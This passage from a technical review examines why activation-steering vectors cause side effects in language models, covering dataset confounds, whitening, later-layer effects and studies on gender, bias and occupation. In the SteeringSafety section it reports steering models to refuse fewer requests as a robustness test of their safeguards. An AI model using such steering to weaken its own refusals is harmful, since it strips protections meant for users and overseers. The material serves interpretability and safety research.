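Whitening can reduce contamination without a list of confounds. It uses the fact that gender varies within each set, since some nurses are men and some of the other people are women. Being a nurse does not vary within either set. The whitened direction is

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ v

where Σ_W is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much the activations vary around the average of their own set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parts of v that lie along directions with a lot of variation. The result is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for telling two groups apart.

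In the example, the variance of gender is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 among the nurses and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 among the others, or 0.125 on average. If noise adds a variance of 0.01 in every direction, the total is 0.01 along a and 0.135 along g, and so

w ∝ a/0.01 + 0.7g/0.135 ∝ a + 0.05g

Whitening therefore cuts the weight of "female" from 0.7 to about 0.05. But this reduction depends on the exceptions. If every nurse were a woman and every other person a man, gender would not vary within either set, and both v and w would point along a + g. No method could separate the two concepts using those examples alone. Braun notes that whitening also changes nothing when the activations vary equally in all directions.

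In a real model, Σ_W has thousands of rows and columns, and researchers usually estimate it from fewer examples than that, so the estimate has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant to the variance in every direction, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* describes, but this weakens the correction. Adding 0.1 in the example leaves "female" with a weight of 0.33 instead of 0.05, and adding a very large constant gives back the difference of means.

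### Why the best reader may be a poor writer

Whitening finds the direction that best detects a concept. As *The Geometry of Truth* showed for probes, this can differ from the best direction to add. For example, suppose the model's directions for "nurse" (a) and "female" (g) have a cosine of 0.3. The direction a − 0.3g detects "nurse" without responding to "female", but adding it to an activation adds one unit of "nurse" and removes 0.3 of a unit of "female". To add only "nurse", the direction to use is a.

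This problem is well known in brain imaging. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* explains that the weights of a linear classifier can reflect correlations among its inputs instead of the sources of brain activity. The standard correction multiplies the weights by the covariance of the inputs. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that applying this correction to the whitened direction gives a multiple of the difference of means. In the example with 90% and 20%, the correction would therefore bring back the 0.7g that whitening had almost removed.

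Sadeghi and Becker also compared the two uses in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, they computed a series of directions ranging from a whitened one to the difference of means, then tested how well each detected the concept and how strongly it steered the model. To compare steering fairly, they set the strengths so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

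The best detectors were only partly whitened, near the middle of the series. They ranked a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference of means. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was. For truthfulness, the best detector steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment, a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for detection and steering.

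These results weaken the case for whitening as a way to get a clean steering vector. But they don't show that the difference of means was clean, because Sadeghi and Becker measured only the effect on the target concept. A vector that worked partly through a confound would also have scored well.

### A planted confound

Xenos and colleagues also measured how much the topic confound they planted in their examples harmed steering. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts include fishing vocabulary and negative reviews of art. They sorted the instructions into five topics and built two datasets of the same size, one with the natural mix of topics and one skewed towards a single topic. Each concept's steering vector was the average for that concept minus the average over all concepts. The score, from 0 to 2, combines how well the steered text expresses the concept,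 how well it follows the instruction and how well it reads.

The skewed dataset cut the average score from 0.565 to 0.306. The skewed vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so its topic component was about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector. When Xenos and colleagues used their knowledge of the topics to subtract this component, the score rose to 0.583. Removing one direction reversed the entire drop, which is strong evidence that the topic component had caused it.

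Their own method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, does not need topic labels. It keeps the part of the vector that lies in directions where the target's examples spread widely and the examples of other concepts do not. For each concept c, S_c is the scatter, a matrix that records how far the concept's examples lie from the overall average in every direction. The method computes

A = S_target − r × (average S_c of the other concepts)

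where r sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other concepts. It then projects the steering vector onto the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. Examples of other concepts also vary in topic, so the projection tends to discard the topic component. On the skewed dataset, it reduced the cosine with the topic to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543, or 88% of what the method scored on the natural mix.

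Projection also helped without a planted confound. Across all 50 AxBench concepts in the evaluation, it raised the score of the plain difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model. This suggests that ordinary datasets contaminate steering vectors too, although projection may help for other reasons, such as removing random noise. The benefit peaked when the method used about 20 other concepts for comparison and fell with 50, perhaps because a larger pool is more likely to include concepts correlated with the target, and penalising those can remove part of the target.

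A sparse autoencoder can be misleading when used to look for unwanted concepts in a steering vector. Mayne and colleagues describe earlier work that used one to list the features in steering vectors. Some features seemed irrelevant to the behaviour, and removing them sometimes improved steering, as one would expect if they were unwanted concepts. But when Mayne and colleagues put a vector of zeros through a sparse autoencoder, four of the five strongest features were also among the five strongest for a real steering vector. Both lists mostly reflected the autoencoder's built-in offsets.

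### A vector for the answer label

Contamination can make a steering vector look successful when it has not changed what the researcher meant to change. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* gives a clear example, in which a model had to decide whether a statement follows from a premise ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered "entailment" every time, so it got all 4,957 contradictions wrong. The steering vector came from contrasting the model's correct answers with its mistakes. Nearly all the correct answers were for entailments and all the contradictions were among the mistakes, so the gap in the label was close to 1.

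Steering raised accuracy to 100% when the vector was active only on the kinds of question the model had been getting wrong. But on questions the model already answered well, the same vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, turning 298 of the 500 answers into false contradictions.

Further tests suggest that the vector had little to do with reasoning. Adding a fixed bonus to the score of one label gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tests. Adding the vector only where the model gives its final label produced the whole improvement, while adding it only during the written reasoning produced none. The problem also appeared on a set of more natural sentences, where a vector built the same way reduced accuracy to 35.4% on questions the model had answered with at least 95% accuracy.

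The paper proposes balancing the correct and incorrect answers within each label. That could work for a model that gets some contradictions right, but this one got none right. Without any correct contradictions, the examples gave no way to separate the label from the wrong answers, just as a set of nurses who are all women gives no way to separate occupation from gender.

### When balanced examples are not enough

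In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) had already found that balancing the examples did not always remove the influence of answer format. They built steering vectors from 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality and opinions, and randomised whether "A" or "B" stood for the target behaviour. They then measured the effect of steering on each question, whereas earlier studies had mostly reported averages. For several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. In some, much of the variation in the effect depended on whether the target answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", although the examples were balanced on both.

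This partly supports the second view. Datasets that were easy to steer in one of the two models tended to be easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so Tan and colleagues conclude that success depends mostly on the dataset. But treating h as a sum of directions cannot explain why the letters still mattered after balancing. Balancing removes a direction for "A" from v only if that direction is the same for every behaviour. If the model represents a behaviour differently when the answer is "A", the balanced vector is an average that may not work well for either letter. The vector may also have contained no direction for the letter, with later layers processing it differently depending on the letter.

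Bhattarai and Alhanai looked for a measure that predicts from the examples alone whether a vector will work. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the variation within the two sets. It correlated at 0.76 with steering success across 38 datasets and six models. In their artificial activations, where they knew the true directions, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one. Its correlation with the largest overlap between the true directions was −0.01.

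This suggests that a good estimate matters more for steering than the model's own geometry. But the other features in the artificial data were random noise with no built-in correlation with the target, and the study measured steering success but not side effects. The ratio also doesn't reliably indicate contamination. Compared with half-and-half sets, the skewed sets in the nurse example raise the squared length of v from 1 to 1.49 and reduce the variation due to gender, so the ratio improves even though the direction is more contaminated.

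### The first view's reply

Balancing the texts may not balance the activations. An and colleagues found that a stereotypically feminine occupation moved the model's representation of a name towards "female". Even with every mention of gender removed from both sets, the activations for nurses might still be closer to "female", because the model infers gender from the occupation. Stating each person's gender would help, but the stereotype might still have some effect on the activations.

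The main reply is that balancing the examples cannot remove an overlap that is in the model. If a and g have a cosine of c, the dot product of the estimate with g is c plus the gap, and balancing removes only the gap. The table gives the cosine between the estimated "nurse" direction and "female" for two imaginary models, using the same frequencies and noise as before.

| Estimate of "nurse" | Model with a cosine of 0 | Model with a cosine of 0.3 |
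|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, 90% and 20% female | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Difference of means, balanced | 0 | 0.30 |
| Whitened, 90% and 20% female | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Only the balanced difference of means gives the correct angle for both models. Whitening gives almost the same small cosine for both, because it turns the estimate away from "female" even when the model's own "nurse" direction points partly toward "female". A low cosine after whitening, or after a projection that also penalises shared variation, is therefore not evidence that the model represents the concepts separately.

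## Third view: side effects arise in the layers after the edit

On the third view, most side effects arise when later layers process the edited activation, so the angle between two directions at the point of the edit is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a researcher has found a model's exact "nurse" direction, and it is at right angles to "female". Adding it to an activation halfway through the model leaves the reading of "female" at that layer unchanged. But if the remaining layers normally raise "female" when a text mentions a nurse, they will probably raise it after this edit too. An and colleagues' experiment, in which a stated occupation shifted the gender of a name, suggests that models do compute gender from occupation.

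### From a push to a behaviour

Let F stand for everything the model computes between the layer of the edit and a later layer where someone reads the behaviour. Adding αv to the activation h changes the result from F(h) to F(h + αv). If F is close to linear over that distance, then

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αWv

Here W is the Jacobian of F, a matrix that records how fast each number in the later activation changes with each number in the earlier one. Let v_i be the direction that strengthens behaviour i, and r_j the direction that reads behaviour j at the later layer. One unit of push along v_i then changes the reading of j by about

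r_j · W v_i

Ong and colleagues use this product to forecast side effects, with a W fitted to unsteered text.

The formula also shows what a cosine leaves out. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activation it received. For a single layer, W is therefore I + A, where I leaves the push as it is and A gives the layer's response to it. The effect on j splits into two parts:

r_j · v_i + r_j · A v_i

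The first part is the direct overlap between the push and the reading direction. The second comes from the layer's own computation, so no angle measured at the edit includes it. With fifteen layers after the edit, W is a product of fifteen such matrices, which expands into 2¹⁵ = 32,768 terms, and only one of them is the direct overlap. The indirect part can therefore arise in many ways, but most of the other terms may be tiny, so their number alone doesn't prove that the indirect part is larger.

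All this depends on the later layers being roughly linear for pushes of the usual size. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, report that they are. In models of several sizes and designs, a linear approximation of each layer was accurate near the activations the model produces. A layer's Jacobians at different activations were also strongly correlated, so a single W can be used for many inputs. They used the Jacobians to calculate how hard to push at each layer to reach a chosen target, and they note that many steering methods ignore how a push changes as it passes through the model.

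However, their approximation covers only edits to the last token. Ong and colleagues, like many others, steer at every token, and attention then carries each change forward to later tokens. A W for one token does not include these effects on later tokens.

Any fixed W is also an average over inputs, so r_j · W v_i can at best predict the average side effect. If the later layers were exactly linear, a given push would have the same effect on every text. But in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) experimented with 100 concepts and found that outcomes varied from sample to sample even when the steering vectors were well aligned with the target. Their explanation is closer to the first view. They argue that concepts overlap and that each sample contains a different mixture of them, which can help or hinder the push.

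### Two directions at right angles

A case with two dimensions is enough to separate the angle from the side effect. Let the first number in an activation be the amount of "nurse" and the second the amount of "female", and let the later layers multiply the activation by

W = [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. These layers pass both concepts on and add half a unit of "female" for every unit of "nurse".

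The "nurse" direction is (1, 0) and the "female" direction is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. The later layers turn a push of one unit along "nurse" into (1, 0.5), which raises "female" by 0.5. They leave a push of one unit along "female" at (0, 1), so "nurse" doesn't change. No cosine could predict both results, because the cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is pushed.

The measured overlap also depends on the layer. A researcher who compared the two pushes after the later layers would find a cosine of 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, and might conclude that the model represents the concepts in overlapping directions.

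In this model, the push that raises only "nurse" is (1, −0.5), which the later layers turn into (1, 0). Its cosine with "female" is −0.45, so a clean edit has to point partly away from "female". In general, a push leaves behaviour j unchanged if it is at right angles to Wᵀr_j, the reading direction for j carried back to the layer of the edit. For "female", that direction is (0.5, 1). An angle at the layer of the edit therefore does determine the side effect, but calculating that angle requires knowing the later layers.

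Later layers can also remove the effect of an overlap. Suppose the "nurse" direction is (1, 0.3), which has a cosine of 0.29 with "female", and the link in W is −0.3 instead of 0.5. A push along "nurse" then arrives as (1, 0), with no effect on "female". The two directions might also overlap only in a part of the activation that later layers don't use. The vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8, but if no later layer uses the third number, the two vectors' effects are as separate as those of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

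Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that such ignored directions are common in language models. They steered two models on each of five traits, including formality and sentiment, with either a difference of means or the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Yet in all ten cases, the trait scores of the texts steered with each vector differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

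The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. This is a real possibility, since a principal component has no natural sign and the formula implies that reversing it should reverse its effect. The theoretical argument also doesn't guarantee that any direction has exactly no effect, because a model produces far more output scores than an activation has dimensions. But the third view only requires many directions to have little effect, which is much more plausible.

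### Links without overlap

A model can learn the 0.5 in the example from correlated text without moving the two directions closer together. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for a network to store that two items occur together. In associative memory, each item has its own direction, roughly at right angles to all the others, and a weight matrix records the pairs. In geometric memory, there is no such matrix between the items, and the dot product of their vectors gives the strength of the association, so related items have to overlap, as they do in word2vec.

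For "nurse" (a) and "female" (g), the associative version is the matrix 0.5 g aᵀ. It measures the amount of "nurse" in the activation and outputs half as much "female". Adding it to I gives the W of the example. The reverse link, from "female" to "nurse", would be a separate entry, 0.5 a gᵀ, which the model may or may not learn.

According to theoretical work cited by Noroozizadeh and colleagues, one layer with enough weights can store roughly m² such links between items in m dimensions, or about 17 million for activations with 4,096 dimensions. Associative storage is also useful for a language model. The model can infer that a nurse whose gender is unspecified is probably a woman, and still represent a male nurse accurately, because the concepts "nurse" and "woman" remain separate in the activation itself.

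In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied directions that control whether a language model refuses a request. They found that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are orthogonal. They therefore define a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet only if intervening on either one doesn't change how strongly the model represents the other, through any linear or nonlinear interaction in the network. The "nurse" and "female" directions in the example don't meet this standard, although they are orthogonal.

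### Steering four labelled concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran the most detailed experiment on whether separate features have separate effects. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence had four labels:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
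- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, positive, and about science. Including more sentences that were both positive and about science raised the correlation between those two labels, which could be set anywhere from 0 to 1.

They ran the sentences through two models with fixed weights, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder to extract features from the activations. One kind, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences instead of from single activations.

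Mueller and colleagues first tested whether the extractors found the right concepts. For each concept, they picked the feature that correlated with it most strongly and checked that correlation on test sentences in which the concepts were unrelated. The probes did much better than the sparse autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9 in the training sentences. The probes' scores, and those of one type of sparse autoencoder, stayed level up to 0.5 and then fell. The shift autoencoders' scores held up even at 1. Even then, the sentences about other domains kept an even mix of sentiments, which may have left enough exceptions to tell the concepts apart. Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with a good extractor, correlations between concepts matter little for identification unless they are nearly complete.

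Most features also responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to perform at its best. Judging by these results, steering a feature should change one concept and leave the others alone.

To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the most influential feature for each concept and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used probes at the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept. Selectivity is the change in the target concept divided by the total change in all unrelated concepts. Independence is the change in a concept caused by its own feature, divided by the total change in that concept caused by the features for unrelated concepts. Neither ratio counts effects between values of the same concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, since making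 a sentence more positive has to make it less negative.

The table gives average scores at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 between positive sentiment and science in the extractor's training sentences. A ReLU autoencoder keeps every feature with a positive value, and a Top-K autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest.

| Model and extractor | Selectivity at 0.1 | Selectivity at 0.9 | Independence at 0.1 | Independence at 0.9 |
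|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-70M, Top-K | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-70M, shift | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Top-K | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, shift | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

A selectivity of 0.30 means that the unrelated concepts together changed more than three times as much as the target. The four concepts have eleven values in all, and each value has seven to nine unrelated ones, so a push that changed everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The features were only a little more selective than that. The best feature for each extractor and correlation scored far above the average, between 0.61 and 2.74, but in seven of the twelve cases it still changed the unrelated concepts more in total than its target.

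Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 did not generally make steering less precise. Across the twelve pairs of scores in the table, the score rose in seven, stayed the same in two and fell in three, never by more than 0.05. This does not fit well with the second view, which would predict more side effects from more strongly correlated examples.

### Additive effects are not selective ones

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of the two separate effects. The sum explained between 93% and 100% of the variation in the combined effect at both levels of correlation, and 100% throughout in Pythia-70M. They call two features disjoint if their effects add up in this way, and they distinguish this from independence, which requires that steering one concept leave the other unchanged.

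Additivity is what the linear formula predicts for any W. Pushing by x along v_i and by y along v_k changes the reading of j by

r_j · W(x v_i + y v_k) = x (r_j · W v_i) + y (r_j · W v_k)

In the two-dimensional example, pushing one unit along "nurse" raises "female" by 0.5, and pushing one unit along "female" raises it by 1. Doing both raises it by 1.5, so the effects are additive. But the push along "nurse" is no more selective than before, because it still contributes a third of that increase.

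Two pushes can also pass a test of selectivity for "female" but fail a test of additivity. Suppose a later layer raises "female" only when both "hospital" and "night shift" are strong. Each push alone would then leave "female" unchanged, but the two together would raise it.

The additive effects are evidence that the model's response to these edits is close to linear, even for features at several times their usual maximum. This makes the formula more credible. Mueller and colleagues take the additive effects as a sign that the features operate in separate subspaces, meaning separate parts of the activation space, but two features that point in exactly the same direction would also have additive effects in a linear model. Still, they rightly conclude that showing that two features don't interact is not enough to show that either controls only one concept.

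### Only the extractor's data were correlated

The correlation in this experiment was in the sentences used to train the extractors. The language models had already been trained on ordinary text, and Mueller and colleagues did not change the models' weights. Any overlap between "science" and "positive" in Gemma-2-2B was therefore the same whether the correlation was 0.1 or 0.9. So the flat scores don't show how correlated pretraining text affects a model, which is the subject of the first view.

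The evidence against the second view is also limited. Mueller and colleagues correlated only one pair of values but averaged their scores over every concept, so a side effect between science and positive sentiment could have grown without moving the average much. They do report no significant change in the overall pattern across the full grid of effects. More importantly, the case for the second view rests mainly on the difference of means, which uses labels, and the experiment did not steer with it. A sparse autoencoder doesn't use labels, so an imbalance between two labelled sets cannot enter its features directly.

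The third view has a problem here too. If side effects arise in the layers after an edit, an edit at the last layer should cause none beyond those from direct overlap. Mueller and colleagues trained the shift autoencoders on the final layer, where they also applied the concept probes, so no later layers could spread the edit's effects. They trained the other autoencoders in the table on the middle layer. Yet at a correlation of 0.1, the shift autoencoders were only slightly more selective than the others, scoring 0.33 against 0.27 and 0.30 in Pythia-70M, and 0.30 against 0.25 in Gemma-2-2B. In pilot runs, the other autoencoders also tended to steer worse when trained on the final layer.

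The comparison isn't clean, because the shift autoencoders differ from the others in more than their layer. Still, it suggests that a large part of the side effects came from overlap between the features and the probes' directions. Separating the two causes would require adding the same kind of vector at successive layers and checking how much of each side effect r_j · v_i already accounts for.

### The first view's reply

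Supporters of the first view can accept the argument about later layers and still blame the training text. A model starts with random weights, so if its later layers turn "nurse" into "female", they learned to do so from text in which the two occur together. In their view, correlated text causes the side effect whether the model stores the correlation as an angle between directions or as an entry in W.

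Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence for this. For each kind of fact, they fitted a linear map by averaging the Jacobian from a middle layer to the final one over eight examples, so the map is a W in the sense used here. The correlation they found between successful edits and co-occurrence therefore concerns what the later layers do, not the angle between two directions. But the average Jacobian tended to underestimate the size of the change, so they had to scale up each map. And because they left out occupation and gender, we can only infer a learned link from "nurse" to "female" from other kinds of fact.

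Making this reply means conceding that, if the correlation is in W, a researcher could measure the angle between "nurse" and "female" perfectly and still fail to predict the side effect. Researchers who held the first view would then be correct about the origin of the problem but would look for it in the wrong place.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues' experiments suggest that the first view may need less qualification. They trained transformers to memorise the connections in artificial graphs, in which each item is linked to a few neighbours. On small graphs, the networks ended up with the geometric solution, although it took about a hundred training steps to learn and the associative one could be learned in as few as two. The same architecture could store every connection associatively when the researchers froze the items' vectors. In larger graphs, items at opposite ends of the same path came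 to have similar vectors, although they were never neighbours in the training data.

If language models develop in the same way, a link between "nurse" and "female" might begin in the weights and later become an overlap between directions. But this change was incomplete in transformers. Their vectors were less strongly geometric than those of a simpler network with no intermediate layers, which could store the associations only as overlap. The graphs also had no counterpart to text about male nurses, which a language model can predict better if it keeps occupation and gender separate.

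## What steering has been found to disturb

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues steered instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on five safety behaviours, one at a time, and measured the effects on many others. The first edit made the models refuse fewer requests, which tests how robust their safeguards are. The second aimed to reduce intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and the third aimed to reduce extrinsic hallucinations, which have no support in the prompt or the training data. The fourth aimed to reduce implicit bias (stereotyped answers), and the fifth aimed to reduce explicit bias (agreement with toxic statements about a group).

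The tests used 18 datasets. Besides the five steered behaviours, they covered:

- social behaviours, such as sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user), favouring a brand, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, such as avoiding common misconceptions
- normative judgment, meaning everyday moral choices and political views

Siu and colleagues compared five methods, which differ both in how they find a direction and in how they use it.

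| Method | Direction | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference of means | Removes the component along the direction, at every layer |
| ACE | Difference of means | Resets that component to its average in the negative examples, at one layer |
| CAA | Difference of means from multiple-choice questions | Adds the direction at one layer, only to tokens after the instruction |
| PCA | First principal component of the activations | Adds the direction at one layer, to every token |
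| LAT | First principal component of differences between random pairs of activations | Adds directions at several layers |

For each method, they chose the layer and strength that scored best on a validation set. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much (an average KL divergence above 0.1). If y is the score on a dataset before steering and y′ the score after it, the two main measures are

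effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y), over the target behaviour's datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²), over all the other datasets

Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 gives an effectiveness of 0.5, because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. Entanglement includes improvements as well as harm, and the squaring gives large changes more weight. If the score on one of ten datasets changed by 0.3 and the others stayed the same, entanglement would be about 0.095.

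Social behaviours and normative judgment changed most, whichever behaviour was the target. Their entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models, while reasoning stayed below 2% in all three. In individual results, scores on social behaviours fell by up to 76%, and making models refuse less lowered scores on moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against bias closed at most 20% of the gap but changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated.

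Some of the difference between social behaviours and reasoning may be noise. Each social behaviour had only about 110 test prompts. If an edit flipped a fifth of the answers at random, with each flip equally likely to raise or lower the score, the score would typically move by about 4 points. Noise is a weaker explanation for the normative judgment results, because the two datasets had 750 test prompts each and the same rate of flipping would move their scores by only about 1.6 points. Siu and colleagues also advise reading the social results as trends, since a language model judged the answers and its judgments agreed only moderately well with people's.

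The political shifts are a problem for simple versions of both the first and the second view. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. When the target was intrinsic hallucination, Gemma moved left and Llama moved right. If correlated text or correlated examples caused the shift, we would expect both models to move the same way, since they presumably learned from similar text and Siu and colleagues steered them with the same datasets. But the search for the best steering strength could also choose negative values. With PCA, it chose −3 for Gemma and 1 for Llama, so Gemma was steered against its direction while Llama was steered along its own.

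### Different methods disturb different things

CAA and PCA both reduced extrinsic hallucination in Llama. They raised accuracy by roughly half, but only to about 11% on the validation set. PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but CAA increased it. If a fixed overlap between the two behaviours in the model had caused this increase, PCA should have produced it too. The second view explains the difference more easily, because each method can pick up a different mixture of other concepts along with the target.

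In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average and none was clearly best, but the vectors often pointed in different directions. Many different vectors may therefore strengthen the same behaviour, each with its own side effects.

However, CAA and PCA also edited different layers and different tokens. A comparison of ACE and DIM in Qwen avoids part of this problem. For both kinds of hallucination, the search chose the same layer for the two methods, and both compute the difference of means from the same examples, so they used the same direction and differed only in how they edited the activations. The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement was 1.20 for ACE and 0.49 for DIM. Any contamination of the direction was the same for both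 methods, so it cannot explain the gap. How the activations are edited evidently matters too, which fits the third view better, although we can't tell from the ratio whether ACE disturbed less or simply worked better on its target.

Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the cause, which is closest to the first view, but only as a hypothesis. They note that several explanations for the differences between methods fit their data. Their main results also don't include a comparison with a random direction of equal strength. The limit on KL divergence keeps the overall disturbance small, but without that comparison we can't tell how much steering in a random direction would change the social or political scores.

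*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that strengthening refusal-related features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on those tests, so refusals did not cause the drop.

### Steering only some prompts

Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering, which applies the edit only when the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and a reference vector exceeds a threshold. They dropped the KL limit for this test. With neither the limit nor the condition, steering became more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. For refusal, adding the condition kept entanglement near the level reached with the KL limit, and steering remained fully effective. For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most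 effective setting and added only a little entanglement.

The edit worked poorly for bias. The bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the edit was often active when it should not have been.

Conditional steering reduces side effects by not applying the edit on unrelated prompts. It doesn't separate two behaviours on a prompt where the edit is active. In Llama, conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination still made explicit bias much worse and lowered scores on moral questions. The reduction in side effects therefore isn't evidence for any of the three views over the others.

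### Gender, bias and occupation

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had already reported side effects between related social concepts. The company steered its model Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on that model, using each feature at strengths from −20 to 20. General knowledge scores changed little between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range for all 29 features.

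Within the safe range, steering with a feature that was active in discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Steering with a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9. Anthropic did not report a test with random directions, but the other features are a partial substitute because they had very different effects over the same range of strengths.

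Prompts produced a similar link between abortion and immigration. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a prompt to adopt generally anti-abortion views led to anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% for generally pro-abortion-rights views. No steering vector was involved, so the cause cannot be a contaminated vector, and the model itself must connect the two topics, as one would expect from political text. But a *strongly* pro-abortion-rights prompt produced 41% anti-immigration answers, so the connection does not follow a simple left-right scale.

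The appendix also gives Claude's completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, they used both "he" and "she". With the gender bias feature at 5, Claude used "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, far outside the safe range, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead. Steering the gender bias feature changed the occupation in this example, but it is only one prompt.

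Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, tested the same link more systematically. They asked Qwen-1.8B what people with various first names did for work in a given industry. The names were the only clue to gender. The largest gaps between female and male names were for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare, and for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology. Removing the gender component of the activations narrowed most of these gaps.

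Cyberey and colleagues wanted this result, but it is still a coupling, because editing gender changed the occupations. On the third view, the reason could be that the later layers can no longer use gender to guess an occupation. On the second view, the gender vector itself may contain stereotypes, since they derived it partly from sentences with stereotypically masculine and feminine adjectives. They reported no comparison with a random direction.

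*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) measured how changing a person's gender in Llama-2-7B's activations affects information about their profession. A simple method shifts the average activation for one gender to that for the other. It made words of the new gender more likely than words of the old one in 81.4% of cases. A new probe could still identify the profession 56.2% of the time, the same as before the edit. A more complex method encodes the activation, changes the gender and decodes the result. It succeeded in 99.2% of cases but lowered probe accuracy on profession by 6.7 points.

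Most of that 6.7-point loss probably came from imperfect reconstruction of the activations, not from a link between gender and occupation. Repeating the method throughout a longer text let reconstruction errors accumulate, which made both the writing and the profession readings worse. A variant that avoided this build-up removed every observed marker of the original gender and left accuracy on profession almost unchanged. The simple method's perfect result does not rule out a side effect on profession, because a probe trained after the edit can adapt to a uniform shift and could stay just as accurate even if every activation had moved towards "nurse".

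Gender edits can apparently be fairly selective. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) steered gender and race in simulated decisions about trials, credit, college admissions and medical diagnosis. Their method removes an activation's existing gender component, then adds a chosen amount. They report that steering had little effect on other variables relevant to the decision, and that it isolated the concept better than changing the prompt's wording did.

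The same kind of steering may have different effects after a model is fine-tuned. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, a difference that an overall bias score can hide.

None of these studies steered along an occupation direction and measured the effect on gender. That experiment would most closely match the "nurse" example. Comparing its result with the effect of steering gender on occupation would show whether the coupling is the same in both directions.

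### Warmth, concision and competence

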